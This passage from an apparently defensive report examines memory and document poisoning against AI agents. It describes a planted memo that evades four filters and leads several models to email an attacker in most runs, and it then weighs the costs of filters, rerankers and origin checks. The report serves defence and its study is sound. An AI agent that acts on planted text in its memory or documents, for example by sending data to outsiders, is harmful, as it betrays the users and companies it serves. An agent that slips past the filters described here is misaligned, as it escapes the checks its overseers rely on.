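| Removing the recall tool | What the agent can do | 0% |

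The filters on the user's request never processed the memo, because it came from the document collection. The filters on documents processed it but treated it as an ordinary policy. The attack would have passed all four filters even if a company had installed them together. Adding a layer doesn't reduce the success rate of a kind of attack that the layer always misses.

The document filters failed more because of the detectors used than because of where they were placed. Three much larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each flagged the memo in 50 of 50 trials and flagged none of the harmless documents. But all 50 trials used the same memo, which contained an instruction to send email to an outsider. They don't show whether the models would flag a false ordering address, which contains no such instruction.

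Removing the recall tool worked because it didn't depend on recognising the attack. The defence failed on some other models, which looked up the memo again in the document collection. Mistral Large 3 sent email to the attacker in 39 of 40 runs, gpt-oss-120b in 22 and GLM-5 in 13. A divided memory would have the same weakness if the agent could still search an undivided document collection that contained the planted text.

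Leong concludes that the failed defences could neither identify where the remembered text came from nor stop the step from memory to action. None of the six used origin, so the experiment doesn't measure what separation would have added, but it does suggest choosing layers that use different evidence. AM-Sentry's write policy, its retrieval screen and A-MemGuard all depend on a language model's reading of the text. If they run on the same model, it seems safer to count them as little more than one layer. An origin label, a record of who wrote what and when, and a check on the recipient use different evidence, so they are less likely to fail together. This is an inference, since Leong tested no combinations.

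### What the layers cost when nobody attacks

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of four simple defences in ordinary conversations. The test used the first 150 turns of five dialogues from LoCoMo, a public set of long dialogues with accompanying questions, and asked 255 questions. Bhowmik tested each defence alone, all four together and no defence, with three runs of each setup. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the memories, answered the questions and ran the two defences that need a model. A model from another company graded most of the answers.

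The table shows the change in accuracy compared with no defence, on the 200 questions that could be answered from the dialogues. Added tokens are the defence's own tokens as a share of the undefended agent's token use.

| Defence | What it does | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Added tokens | Harmless content blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | Blocks turns that match any of eight patterns | +0.7 (includes zero) | 0% | None |
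| Origin check | Blocks turns that didn't come from the user | +0.8 (includes zero) | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | Has a model judge each turn before storage | +4.7 (+0.4 to +9.1) | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | Has a model judge each retrieved memory | +0.6 (−2.6 to +3.8) | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | | +4.7 (+0.1 to +9.4) | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one turn changes which memories the system extracts from later turns, so the comparison is between two different stores. That kind of variation can be large. Even the two defences that never blocked anything changed accuracy on one dialogue by 6 and 9 points. The small changes don't prove that the defences don't reduce accuracy either, since the reranker's interval includes a loss of 2.6 points.

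Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the harm. The reranker withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. It evaluated each memory without access to the question or the original turn, and it repeated its mistakes, dropping the same memory 2.4 times on average. In a check of 50 of its decisions, only two were justified by the content. Twenty-six of the other 48 removed something relevant to the question, and three of those 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

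An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. That version used different models to produce the reranker's answers and the baseline's, and a new baseline showed that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. A company comparing defences should therefore use the same model for each.

The defences' low token use may not carry over to other systems. The dialogues had about three new turns for every question, so much of the work was writing memories. A document search system answers many questions for each new document, so a model that judges ten results per question would add a larger share of tokens there. Bhowmik's defences were also basic versions that rarely triggered. Bhowmik notes that on AgentDojo's tasks, false alarms from one injection detector cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

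The study also doesn't measure the drawbacks of separation. Its origin check had nothing to block, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a turn came from and the software treated every turn as the user's. The same check would have blocked every web page if the furniture maker's assistant had used it. The drawbacks are mostly approvals and facts that the assistant can't use, and their size depends on the main model, as PerMIT's mixed results on harmless tasks showed.

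### Choosing layers for a setting

A personal assistant serves one user, reads email and web pages, and can send messages or spend money. At a minimum, it needs origin labels that summaries inherit and a rule that unverified notes can't decide a recipient, a payment or a setting. Ordinary software should enforce that rule when the assistant calls a tool, and ask the user to approve anything new. Letting the assistant answer from unverified notes, as TMA-NM does, seems acceptable if it shows their source. A strict write-time screen is a reasonable addition if a capable model runs it, because it can reduce how many poisoned items the user is asked to approve. Llama 3.1 8B would let most of them through. MemShield and A-MemGuard offer little here, since one assistant writes nearly all the notes and few of them cover the same fact.

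In a company document search, the damage comes mainly from wrong answers. Documents from repositories with a named owner can go into a verified index, while web pages and uploads from outside go into a separate one. Each document also needs a label showing whether it is still in force. Documents change less often than questions arrive, so having a large model screen each document once, when it enters the index, costs much less than having it judge every search result. Checking documents against each other should work better than it does for a personal assistant's notes, because several documents often cover the same subject. When documents disagree, the conflict should go to their owner, because the document that differs from the rest may be the newest policy. If the company later lets the search tool send email, it should add the action check first, because Leong's attack began with a memo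 planted in this kind of collection.

A memory shared by many agents needs the most protection, because one poisoned entry can affect all of them. Partitioning by user or team limits how far it spreads, but the shared part still needs its own verified set. The system should authenticate every writer and quarantine anything an agent derives from outside sources. Promoting an item to the verified set should require two independent sources or human review. MemShield's test of who wrote entries and when fits this setting best, and it could run before promotion as well as at retrieval. It flagged about one in ten clean batches, so a flag should delay an item, not delete it. The same labels have to cover document collections and other agents' notes, or agents may retrieve poisoned content from those.

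Shared memory also needs a check on actions that runs outside the agents, regular searches of the store for forwarding rules and changed addresses, and records for tracing and withdrawing bad items. If the agents make hundreds of payments a day, people can't review each one carefully. The company could require human approval only for first payments to a new account and changes to an existing supplier's details, and have software check the rest against confirmed accounts.
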